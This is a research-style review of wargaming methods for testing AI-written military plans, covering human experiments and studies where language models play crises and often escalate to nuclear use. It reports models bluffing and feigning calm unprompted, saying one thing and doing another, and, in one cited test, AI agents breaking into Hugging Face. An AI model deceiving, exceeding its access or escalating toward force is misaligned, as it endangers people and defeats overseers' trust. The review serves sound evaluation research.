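The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew treated recovering the bodies as an obligation. A tester needs a record of such discussions to check whether an AI adviser was right about people's reasons as well as their actions.

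Neither game had an opponent who could respond or an umpire who decided what the actions achieved. All the teams therefore faced the same situation, which made them easy to compare. But without an opponent or umpire, the games measured first reactions to a crisis. A test of the convoy plan needs a Red cell that can respond to the plan.

### The same question in a game and in a survey

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tested whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a small blast or produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables infrastructure, make nuclear use more likely. They used SIGNAL, an online game in which three players compete for points over five rounds on a map of fictional countries and software applies the rules. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games those two had only high-yield weapons, and in another 216 they also had tailored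 ones.

Tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use in the games by 2%, which is far from statistically significant. Even with 425 games, the margin of error runs from a fall of a third to a rise of more than half. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar crises, and the share recommending nuclear use rose from about 33% to 64% when tailored weapons were available.

The survey's format may explain part of that jump. Respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, and could tick as many as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the difference was no longer significant. A questionnaire is a poor substitute for play because a tester who asks officials to rate two written plans could get a similarly misleading answer.

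The rate of nuclear use also differed greatly between the experiments. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of SIGNAL games, compared with 9% of Schneider and colleagues' second-scenario games. SIGNAL's players acted alone, faced live opponents and played for points, whereas Schneider and colleagues' players acted as a cabinet and had to agree on a plan. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

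One known cause is the last round, when players could attack without fear of retaliation. Excluding that round lowers the figure for games without tailored weapons from 73% to 61%. Testers can reduce this problem by not telling players which turn is last.

### How much depends on who plays

The evidence that senior officials play differently comes mainly from archives. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, including SIGMA I-64, to learn why officials held back from nuclear attack. Ludvik (2019) reviews the work in *Article Review 120* and counts twelve games in which players mentioned the fear of retaliation, nine in which they doubted that nuclear weapons would be useful, eight in which they worried about reputation, and three in which they raised ethics.

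The officials were also much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two groups did not play the same game under the same conditions. Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable and objects that the scenario descriptions are too short. One reads only "Poland crisis", so readers can't tell whether nuclear restraint was surprising or whether anyone would have considered an attack.

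Reddie and Goldblum found little difference between SIGNAL games with many educated or expert players and games with few. That doesn't contradict Pauly, because even players with degrees and defence jobs are not cabinet ministers. Other research is divided on whether elites behave differently from the public. Reddie and Goldblum cite work by Joshua Kertzer that found little evidence of a gap, while Lin-Greenberg also cites a study that found a difference. Until researchers settle this question, students' decisions are weak evidence of what a government would do.

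Nationality has received even less attention. Pauly's games were American, and Lin-Greenberg's players represented American forces. Schneider and colleagues, whose players were 71% American, leave the effects of culture to future research. This is a serious gap for anyone testing a plan against a foreign government, because Americans playing that government in the Red cell may still respond as Americans would.

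The evidence on gender is mixed. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) found that men were much more likely than women to act aggressively. In SIGNAL, women's odds of using nuclear weapons first were 28% lower than men's. But in the accompanying survey, women were slightly more inclined than men to recommend nuclear use, though that difference could be due to chance.

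Confidence may matter more than any of these traits. In a 2006 experiment, Dominic Johnson and colleagues had people on networked computers play political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, overestimated their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. In a follow-up study, *Dead Certain* (2012), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues gave 130 men three written crises, including a hijacking and a possible coup. Again, those who felt surer that their policy would work chose more aggressive policies.

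The follow-up was only a partial replication. It included no women. It also measured confidence but not overconfidence, because invented crises have no true outcome. The men rated an option they had already chosen, so some may have become confident only after deciding to attack.

Group discussion can move a decision toward or away from using force. One player in Schneider and colleagues' game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. In one of Lin-Greenberg's teams, an officer argued repeatedly against an immediate strike but lost the argument. None of these experiments had individuals and teams play the same game, and Reddie and Goldblum list that comparison among the open questions.

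The findings have very different amounts of support:

| Finding | Where it appeared | Has anyone repeated it? |
|---|---|---|
| People playing governments usually avoid nuclear use | Archived games studied by Pauly, and the games of Schneider and colleagues | Yes, with different researchers, players and decades, but SIGNAL's lone players behaved differently |
| Losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crew | Games and a survey by Lin-Greenberg | Yes, but by the same researcher |
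| Confident players are more aggressive | The 2006 game, and written crises by Johnson and colleagues | Partly, by much the same team |
| Women are less aggressive than men | McDermott and colleagues, and first use in SIGNAL | Yes, but not in SIGNAL's survey |
| A cyber weapon makes nuclear use more likely | Schneider and colleagues | No, it comes from one series of games |
| Tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely | The survey by Reddie and Goldblum | No, their own game did not confirm it |

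### The dispute over method

Advocates of experimental wargames say randomisation lets them establish causes, which traditional games can rarely do because organisers change several things at once. They also think games produce more realistic decisions than surveys. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie says a person filling in a form has "no skin in the game", while a player with something to win is more likely to show how they would really respond.

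Schneider and colleagues and Lin-Greenberg both quote Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed games for the US government, on how players come to see a scenario as real or possible. According to Ludvik, Pauly cites a Pentagon official who remarked during the Cuban Missile Crisis on how realistic Schelling's games had been. These accounts are encouraging, but players who find a game realistic may still decide differently than they would in a crisis.

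The main objection, which Rubel raised, is that players take more risks than real commanders. Lin-Greenberg accepts that they may, and thinks short timelines may contribute. Adding a prize does not solve this, because players may then pursue the prize. Johnson and colleagues used written crises in their follow-up partly because people in the earlier game might have been trying to win instead of choosing the policy they thought best.

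Another problem with short scenarios is that players fill the gaps with their own beliefs. In Schneider and colleagues' game, a little over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their second-scenario plans anyway. Many teams also built their aims around a port that appeared only in the background booklet, so a detail that a designer adds as background can affect the result.

Convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, add to the doubt. Many of SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory and a website for paid online tasks. Randomly assigning such players to two versions of a game makes the two groups similar to each other but no more like a cabinet.

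The advocates are right that a well-run experiment can show that a feature changed these players' decisions in this game. The critics object to generalising from these players to real leaders, and randomisation doesn't resolve that objection. Some weaknesses do cancel out when two plans are compared. For example, if players are equally bold with either plan, their boldness gives neither plan an advantage.

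In the blockade, though, players' boldness would probably help plan A. Players who don't fear casualties may keep a convoy sailing towards Red's guns when a real government would turn it back. The inspection plan gets no comparable benefit. The tester should look for such one-sided effects before play, because repeating the game with similar players would reproduce them.

### Who should be in the room

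For the blockade, the Blue cell needs people who have done the work the plan requires: a naval officer, a diplomat and someone who has run an energy or shipping ministry. The Red cell needs people who know how Red's government makes decisions, preferably some who grew up or worked in that country. If the tester is looking for flaws, a shipowner or an insurer may be more useful than another admiral.

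Students can still help by finding faults in the rules and playing many runs cheaply. A sensible compromise is to have experts play a few of the same games. If both groups favour the same plan, the students' larger sample adds some support. If they disagree, the tester should report the results separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

Governments usually decide after discussion, so teams suit this test better than individuals. The drawback is that a team's decision counts only once, which is why Lin-Greenberg treats each game as one observation. By that count, Schneider and colleagues got at most 115 observations per scenario from their 580 players.

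### Assigning players to teams

Randomisation works poorly when there are few players. Suppose twelve people are available, four of them former senior officials, and the tester draws lots for two teams of six. There is a 55% chance that one team will get at least three of the officials. The tester can avoid this by drawing lots among the officials first, so that each team gets two, and then among the other eight. The same method works for nationality or any other trait that seems likely to matter.

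The convoy teams and the inspection teams should also play on the same day where possible. If one group plays in March and the other in May, a real naval incident in April could change how the second group thinks. Lin-Greenberg avoided this by running the two versions in parallel. Somebody with no stake in the advice should draw the lots.

### Whether players may know that an AI wrote the plan

None of these experiments tested advice from an AI system, so the case for hiding its source rests on reasoning, not data. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making hard decisions. The right design depends on whether the tester is judging the plan or how people use it.

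To judge the plan, the tester should hide who wrote it. Players who distrust AI might carry out its plan half-heartedly, while others might follow it too long because they assume the system knows best. One editor should rewrite both plans in the same format and at the same length, since a model's style could give it away. Schneider and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving every team both cyber handouts, even when a handout only said the team had no such weapon.

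The tester should tell players beforehand that they won't learn the source of each plan until afterwards. Before revealing the sources, the tester should ask each player to guess which plan came from the AI. If far more than half guess correctly, the blinding failed, and the tester should say so in the report.

To learn how officials use AI advice, the tester should vary the label instead. Half the teams with each plan would hear that an AI system wrote it, and the other half would hear that staff officers wrote it. If the convoys failed more often only under the AI label, the fault would lie in how people used the advice, not in the plan. This design would give some players false information, so players should agree in advance to possible deception and get a full explanation afterwards.

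When a game is meant to find flaws in a plan, at least one Red team should be exempt from blinding. That team should know that the plan came from an AI and have access to the same model, because a real opponent might know which model Blue consults and could ask it the same question.

### What to record about the players

The tester should record the following for every player:

- job, seniority, nationality, gender and experience of wargames, noted before play
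- the plan the player privately prefers, and the chance of success he or she gives the assigned plan, before the team's discussion
- the arguments the player made, and whether the team overruled them
- the player's guess about who wrote the plan, and the reason for it

The private estimates help separate the group's influence from its members' views, and show whether a team was unusually confident before it started. Recordings capture the arguments better than notes do, because notetakers leave things out. If recording would make officials guarded, the tester can follow Lin-Greenberg and ask every team the same questions after the game.

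Testers who collect these details may be tempted to search them for an explanation after seeing the results. If they check twenty unrelated traits, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, at least one will appear to matter 64% of the time even when none does. Testers should name the one or two traits of interest before play and treat any other apparent effect as a hypothesis to test in another game.

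## Using language models in place of human players

Few experts can convincingly play a foreign government, and few of them can spare a month to play thirty pairs of runs. A language model can play without breaks. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes today's wargaming as costly and opaque, and argues that access to AI tools would bring a wider range of people and ideas into foreign policy debates.

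Whether a model can replace a human player depends on the claim being tested. To test a response claim, such as "Red will harass the convoys but not fire", the model has to behave like the people it replaces, but to test a failure claim it only has to be a capable opponent. Most of the published evidence concerns response claims.

### Setting up a model as a player

A language model does nothing until a program sends it text, so the designer has to put the whole game into words. To play Red in the blockade, the model would need four things:

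- Role: which government it is playing, what that government wants and what it fears.
- Briefing: the situation as Red would know it, without Blue's orders.
- Memory: a record of earlier turns, which the program has to supply again each time.
- Moves: either a menu of permitted actions or an instruction to write orders in free text.

The program passes the model's reply to the umpire, adds the ruling to the record and starts the next turn. Having the model choose from a menu of actions makes runs easy to count and compare, which suits tests of one plan against another. But the model playing Red can't, for example, threaten shipping companies if the designer left that option off the menu. Free text allows such moves and is therefore better for finding flaws in a plan, though an umpire then has to work out what each move achieves.

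Memory also affects play. If the program summarises earlier turns to save space, the summary may omit a promise Blue made in the second turn, and Red will act as if the promise was never made. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) notes that open-ended simulations involve more choices about memory and communication, so an auditor has more variations to check.

Designers also decide how much the model writes before it moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had each model reflect, then forecast, then act. The models could announce one intention and do something else. Payne also gave them a memory of earlier moves, especially shocking ones. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning that researchers can study, although a model's written reasons are not always what produced its choice.

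### How three models compared with experts

The most direct comparison with human players is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which divided 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds into 48 teams. (The conference version gives the number of experts as 107.) Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels.

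In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon, that it had misfired, and that there were casualties among the militia. Every team faced the same second move, regardless of its choices in the first. Teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately from the humans. In each run, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players, with backgrounds based on those of real participants, and then gave the team's decisions. Each model played 80 runs in its final set-up.

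| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by humans (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | n/a | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The match counts are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because a match means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. With only 48 teams, small differences could go undetected. If half the teams chose an action, the margin of error on that share alone would be about 14 percentage points either way.

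No model was closest to the human players on every measure. GPT-3.5 matched them on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically. GPT-4 came closest to the humans in how a restrained first move affected the second. A tester could therefore have chosen a different model depending on which measure they used.

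Some differences between the models and the human players persisted however the researchers set up the game. In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams. In the second, all three were more likely than the teams to increase domestic defence production. The choice of model matters, but switching among these three would not have removed every bias.

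The experiment also varied three features of the crisis, which is closer to what a tester needs when comparing two plans. The human teams' decisions changed with China's posture but not with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 differed only in that it also reacted to the crew's training. This result is encouraging but limited, because the models had only one human effect to reproduce.

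### Too much agreement and too little personality

The simulated discussions imitated real teamwork poorly. Players made short statements and seldom responded to each other except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't fix it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected more capable models to improve further.

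The discussions the models wrote were poor, but they affected the decisions. The models chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, when they wrote a discussion first than when they gave the team's decision directly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought aggressiveness closer to the human level but moved the number of actions further from it. The length of the discussion, which a designer might treat as a technical setting, could determine whether Red fires on a convoy.

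Instructions also affected the models unevenly. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. It made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose "Hold fire unless fired upon", but did not make them fire more.

By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied the players' described age, gender and profession. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath also produced no statistically significant change in either move, for any model.

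This undermines an obvious way to use models in the blockade, which is to have one model play ten different Red governments, some led by cautious admirals and others by reckless ones, and count the results as ten opinions. If the descriptions change only the wording of the orders, the ten results are the same opinion repeated. A tester can check this quickly by running the two most extreme descriptions first and seeing whether the decisions differ.

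### What later tests add

Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o, so these results may not describe current ones. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested newer models in a one-on-one strategy game with fog of war, where each side sees only part of the map. The models bluffed and feigned calm without being told to deceive, which is very different from farcical harmony.

The models were worse at keeping track of what they could not see. Mistakes about the hidden board or the state of the game accounted for 58% of their illegal actions, and only three models carried out the multi-step attack needed for a military win. A model playing Red with the same weakness might send coastguard boats to a channel they had already left. An umpire could reject that order, but would find it harder to notice a mistaken belief that led to a legal order.

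Each model also had a recognisable manner. Gemini was courteous, while Claude and Kimi were terse, but *Age of LLM* describes these differences as stylistic, not strategic. Nobody had assigned these manners, unlike the personalities in Lamparth and colleagues' failed personality test, but the finding similarly suggests that two models can sound different and still play alike.

Objectives may have more influence than personalities. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which language models wrote free-form moves. The models found ways out of the crisis when they set their own agendas, but used nuclear weapons after Red received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause.

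In all of these later games, models played against other models. The games show that newer models play differently from older ones, but not whether the newer models play more like human experts. Researchers would have to repeat Lamparth and colleagues' comparison using current models and new human teams to find out.

### A model plays Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT 4.0 in the Red cell played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchored under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Its five turns covered about 24 hours.

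The institute's instructions assigned weights to Russian priorities and institutions, giving the most weight to Putin's government. Events changed the weights slightly. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. Before each decision, the model had to account for an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

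The model, playing Red, forced the attachés into difficult decisions. When Norway tried to board the platform, Red sent armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Red also invented a plausible legal basis for the platform's presence, and the attachés had to debate how to rebut it.

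Outside experts on Russia found the model too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never tried to intimidate another leader through a private channel, and raised the pressure in small, predictable steps. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no clear Russian aim. The experts also complained that it didn't explain its choices. The instructions had called for a short rationale but not for the alternatives it had rejected.

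Wolfe traces much of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament. The game is therefore weak evidence about how cautious language models are in general. Wolfe suggests adding a rule for humiliation or sudden risk-taking, but the model's outbursts would then reflect the designer's beliefs about Putin and wouldn't be independent evidence that Russia would behave that way.

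The game also had no human Red team for comparison, and relied on experts to judge whether the model's behaviour was plausible. Expert players might have been just as predictable, or might have disagreed with each other about what Russia would do. The game was run only once, so nobody can tell how much of the play would recur. The clearest result is that a model can present human players with specific dilemmas, which is useful even if Russia would choose different ones.

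### Two other military trials

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training centre in Norway, ran its own experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. When AI played the whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". When it worked with people, it explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately. After the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, it followed them much better.

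The NATO Joint Warfare Centre gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The first phase is still a useful warning to testers that a fluent account of a game can hide broken rules. For example, the story may read well even if Red's boats moved twice in one turn and the convoy failed as a result. Software that checks each order against the rules would catch this more reliably than a person reading the story afterwards.

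A larger contest between service members and AI has just started and has no results yet. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that Marine Corps University scheduled it to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Military personnel, government civilians and contractors could apply to play simulations involving drone swarms and carrier groups.

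The opponent in Mindgame comes from the company Strategy Robot and uses computational game theory to adapt its plans during play. A language model appears only in the review tool, where players can ask about their performance afterwards. The results will therefore be of little use for judging language models as players. They could show whether a strong AI opponent finds weaknesses that experienced people miss, provided the organisers publish how the plans failed as well as who won. Because the players are volunteers competing for prizes, the results would be a poor guide to how commanders behave in war.

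### Whether these games say anything about people

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models yield data only about models, and they call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, and a contest between models as a search for good moves. Their objection is strongest where a game's value lies in its debrief. An officer can explain which report he ignored and why, and analysts can compare his explanation with what he did, but researchers still struggle to establish why a model made a particular choice.

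In Lamparth and colleagues' study, GPT-4 chose ten of the actions about as often as the human teams did, so its play gave some information about theirs. But nobody could have known which ten before the humans played. Testers therefore need human runs to tell which of the model's responses are accurate, and having many human runs reduces the need for the model.

League and Dawson, by contrast, expect AI to inform national security decisions at all levels, so they think a game that tests how those decisions hold up under stress needs AI in it. On this view, studying how models behave also shows something about how governments will behave. Panda and Reddie think a nuclear war would most likely still be under human control. Which view is right depends on how much real leaders rely on AI, which will vary between countries and may change quickly. If intelligence showed that Red's government consulted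 a particular model, using that model to advise human Red players would make the blockade game more realistic.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as an expert or professional wargamer does. Cohen argues that people play with survival in mind, have grudges and preferences, and forget things, while a model pursues the goal it is given and draws on more information than any official could remember. Cohen also questions whether a model would keep a secret, citing a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

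Designers tend to overlook that forgetfulness can be useful in a player. They can leave a fact out of Red's briefing, but they can't easily remove it from what the model learned in training. A model might recall an obscure shipping treaty that no minister in the room would know. Secrecy is easier to deal with, because a tester can give the model a secret in practice games and count how often the model reveals it.

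The argument about grudges is less persuasive for a test of advice, because hostility between two governments belongs in the game but a player's dislike of the facilitator would distort the result. "Ever" is also a strong word for a technology that changes this fast. The matrix game that GPT-4 joined without the other players' knowledge shows that a model can at least talk like a player, although that is easier than making an expert's decisions.

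### Models as cheap opponents

None of these objections rules out using a model to look for flaws. A flaw such as the port threat is just as real if a model thought of it rather than an admiral, and the tester can still check it against outside evidence. Panda and Reddie themselves accept using models to write scenarios, assist umpires, analyse notes and help human Red players think through possible responses.

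Model runs cost little, so a game can be repeated enough times to make up for a model opponent that rarely finds the winning move. Suppose a human Red team has a 5% chance of thinking of the port threat and a model has a 1% chance of producing it in each run. At least one of ten human teams would find the threat 40% of the time, while at least one of 200 independent model runs would find it 87% of the time. But if the model never produces the threat, more runs won't help. Using several models, free-text moves and a few human teams guards against this better than adding runs of the same model.

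There is little evidence on how well models do this job. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, notes that research so far has focused on models' behaviour rather than their competence. The general-purpose model GLM-5 defended poorly in the IFPV air-strike experiments, which is a discouraging sign.

A tester can measure how well a model plays the opponent before relying on its results. Planners could write ten convoy plans, each with one known flaw, and mix them with the real plan. If the model exposes eight of the ten flaws, its failure to break the real plan is some evidence that the plan is sound, but if it exposes only two, the tester needs a better opponent. The planted flaws should include slow political ones, such as pressure on insurers, because a model may be good at spotting an unprotected tanker but miss an ally that is about to back out.

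### Five ways a model-run game can mislead

Matlin, who wants an auditable safety case before such games inform decisions, identifies five failure modes. In the blockade, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering: officials who already want the convoys present a game run by models as independent support for them.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can establish why the AI umpire ruled that the shipowners would stay.
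- Role collapse: the model playing Red stops pursuing Red's interests and starts to reason like a neutral analyst.
- Escalation through adjudication: neither side orders an attack, but the umpire turns a collision between two boats into an exchange of fire.
- Failure of strategic imagination: Red tries blockades and warning shots in every run and never thinks of its ports.

Several of these problems get worse when models fill more than one role. In an open-ended game, as Matlin points out, a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game. If the same model plays Red and umpires, it may tend to judge its own orders plausible. Human umpires, or at least a different model with written rules, would reduce that risk.

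Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings. A high score for strategic reasoning wouldn't show that a model stays in role for six turns, or that officials will interpret the results correctly. For the blockade, a safety case would have to state exactly how the government intends to use the game, and support that use with evidence such as comparisons with human teams, results on planted flaws and records of every ruling. Someone other than the model's supplier would need to check it.

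Few tests could meet this standard within the 30 days that the American military allows for adopting a new model. The standard seems right for a game that a government will cite as a reason to send the convoys. It is stricter than necessary for a search that only produces a list of possible flaws, since staff will check each one against outside evidence before changing the plan. The risk in such a search is an empty list, which a hurried minister could easily mistake for approval. A tester who reports "no flaws found" should therefore always report how many of the planted flaws the same opponent missed.

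## Why language models escalate in some simulated crises and not in others

Suppose Red's boats surround a convoy and the island's AI adviser recommends opening fire. Officials would want to know whether the model tends to recommend force in most situations or whether something in their request prompted the recommendation. This is hard to tell from the published experiments because their results differ widely. In one, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of games, while in another, models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers.

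### The first escalation study

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single language model play all eight fictional countries in each run, which lasted 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. A run began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences.

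Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score to compare runs. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the run began peacefully. Countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no model de-escalated over the course of a run.

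Those models are now obsolete, but later studies also have the problem that their instructions may affect the results. In this study, the instructions gave each country goals and a history, and described some as wanting to overturn the world order. Rivera and colleagues warned that such details probably affected the results. They still thought the study informative because they expected real users to give models goals and background too.

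### A tournament between three models

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), the two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to predict what the other would do. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options in words, but not the numbers Payne's program used to rank them.

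In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

The 95% figure is a share of games, and it may include games in which a side threatened a strike without carrying one out, because two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities. Each game also gave the models about 31 chances to choose a nuclear option. Of roughly 650 choices in the tournament, Payne lists 28 at or above the rung for nuclear use, not including choices made on final turns. Those could add at most 42 more, so between 4% and 11% of all choices reached that rung.

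### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules rewarded the use of force. The side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' choices, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. Another rule reduced the value of threats against cities until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

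Some briefings also encouraged escalation. One told players that they faced an imminent nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another told them that the regime's survival was at stake and that they had to consider all options.

Two of the game's three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5–15% risk that the program would move the choice one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower option that the program then raised to an attack on cities. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately.

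But the rules cannot explain why the models behaved differently, since all three played under the same rules. In the scenario where GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, also found large differences between models across 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Models therefore have different dispositions, though the rules also affect how often each one escalates.

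### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had only a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The winners changed sharply, as this table shows (it leaves out games in which a model played itself):

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
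| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

These win rates come from very few games, and Claude's fall and GPT-5.2's rise are partly the same result, because three of Claude's four losses were to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed, since it played Claude in three of its four games without a deadline but only three of its eight games with one.

GPT-5.2's own choices are better evidence of the effect of deadlines. It reached the nuclear-use rung of the escalation ladder in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split this lopsided would have about a 0.3% chance of occurring. In a game over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is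 certain strategic defeat", then struck and won.

Payne suggests that training a model to give harmless answers raises its threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out. However, as he acknowledges, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stakes from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines were about a race for minerals, a feared first strike, regime survival and a military standoff.

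A cleaner comparison would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nothing enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. This gives his explanation some support, but his list of the nine open-ended games does not include the first-strike scenario.

### When players set their own goals

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation in their border crisis, but the models used nuclear weapons only in the third version, where Red had a stated goal. In the first version, the two countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, without any demonstrations.

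League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, though they ran too few games to establish this. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no assigned goals and no menu of moves. They do not know which difference mattered. The only change they describe in the third version is a new objective for Red, so its outcome is slight evidence that models can resort to nuclear weapons without seeing them on a menu.

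### The nearest thing to a re-test

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's three-model tournament with the newer models released since. In the closest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave a different kind of test to eight models, including GPT-5.2 from Payne's tournament. They asked the models to recommend an action in 76 crises. The options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

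The difference between 95% of games and 2% of answers is smaller than it looks. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, a game with 31 choices would have a 47% chance of including at least one. But a 2% rate would not explain why GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear rung in all eight of its deadline games.

The crises in the benchmark had no live opponent, no score and no later turns, and any of these differences could account for the remaining gap. Offering a nuclear option is not enough to make models use it, since the models in the benchmark had that option and rarely chose it. Alarming language alone also had a limited effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the combined rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 points for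 DeepSeek, the most affected model.

A fixed list of options may still leave out milder answers that models would otherwise give. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to questions on crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models proposed 40 alternatives. For 28 of these, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the answer to the option the model usually chose. Of the other twelve, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual choice and four were more forceful.

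The country receiving the advice made a larger difference. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. It also means that tests with invented countries may poorly predict the advice a real government would get.

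### The same question in English and Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

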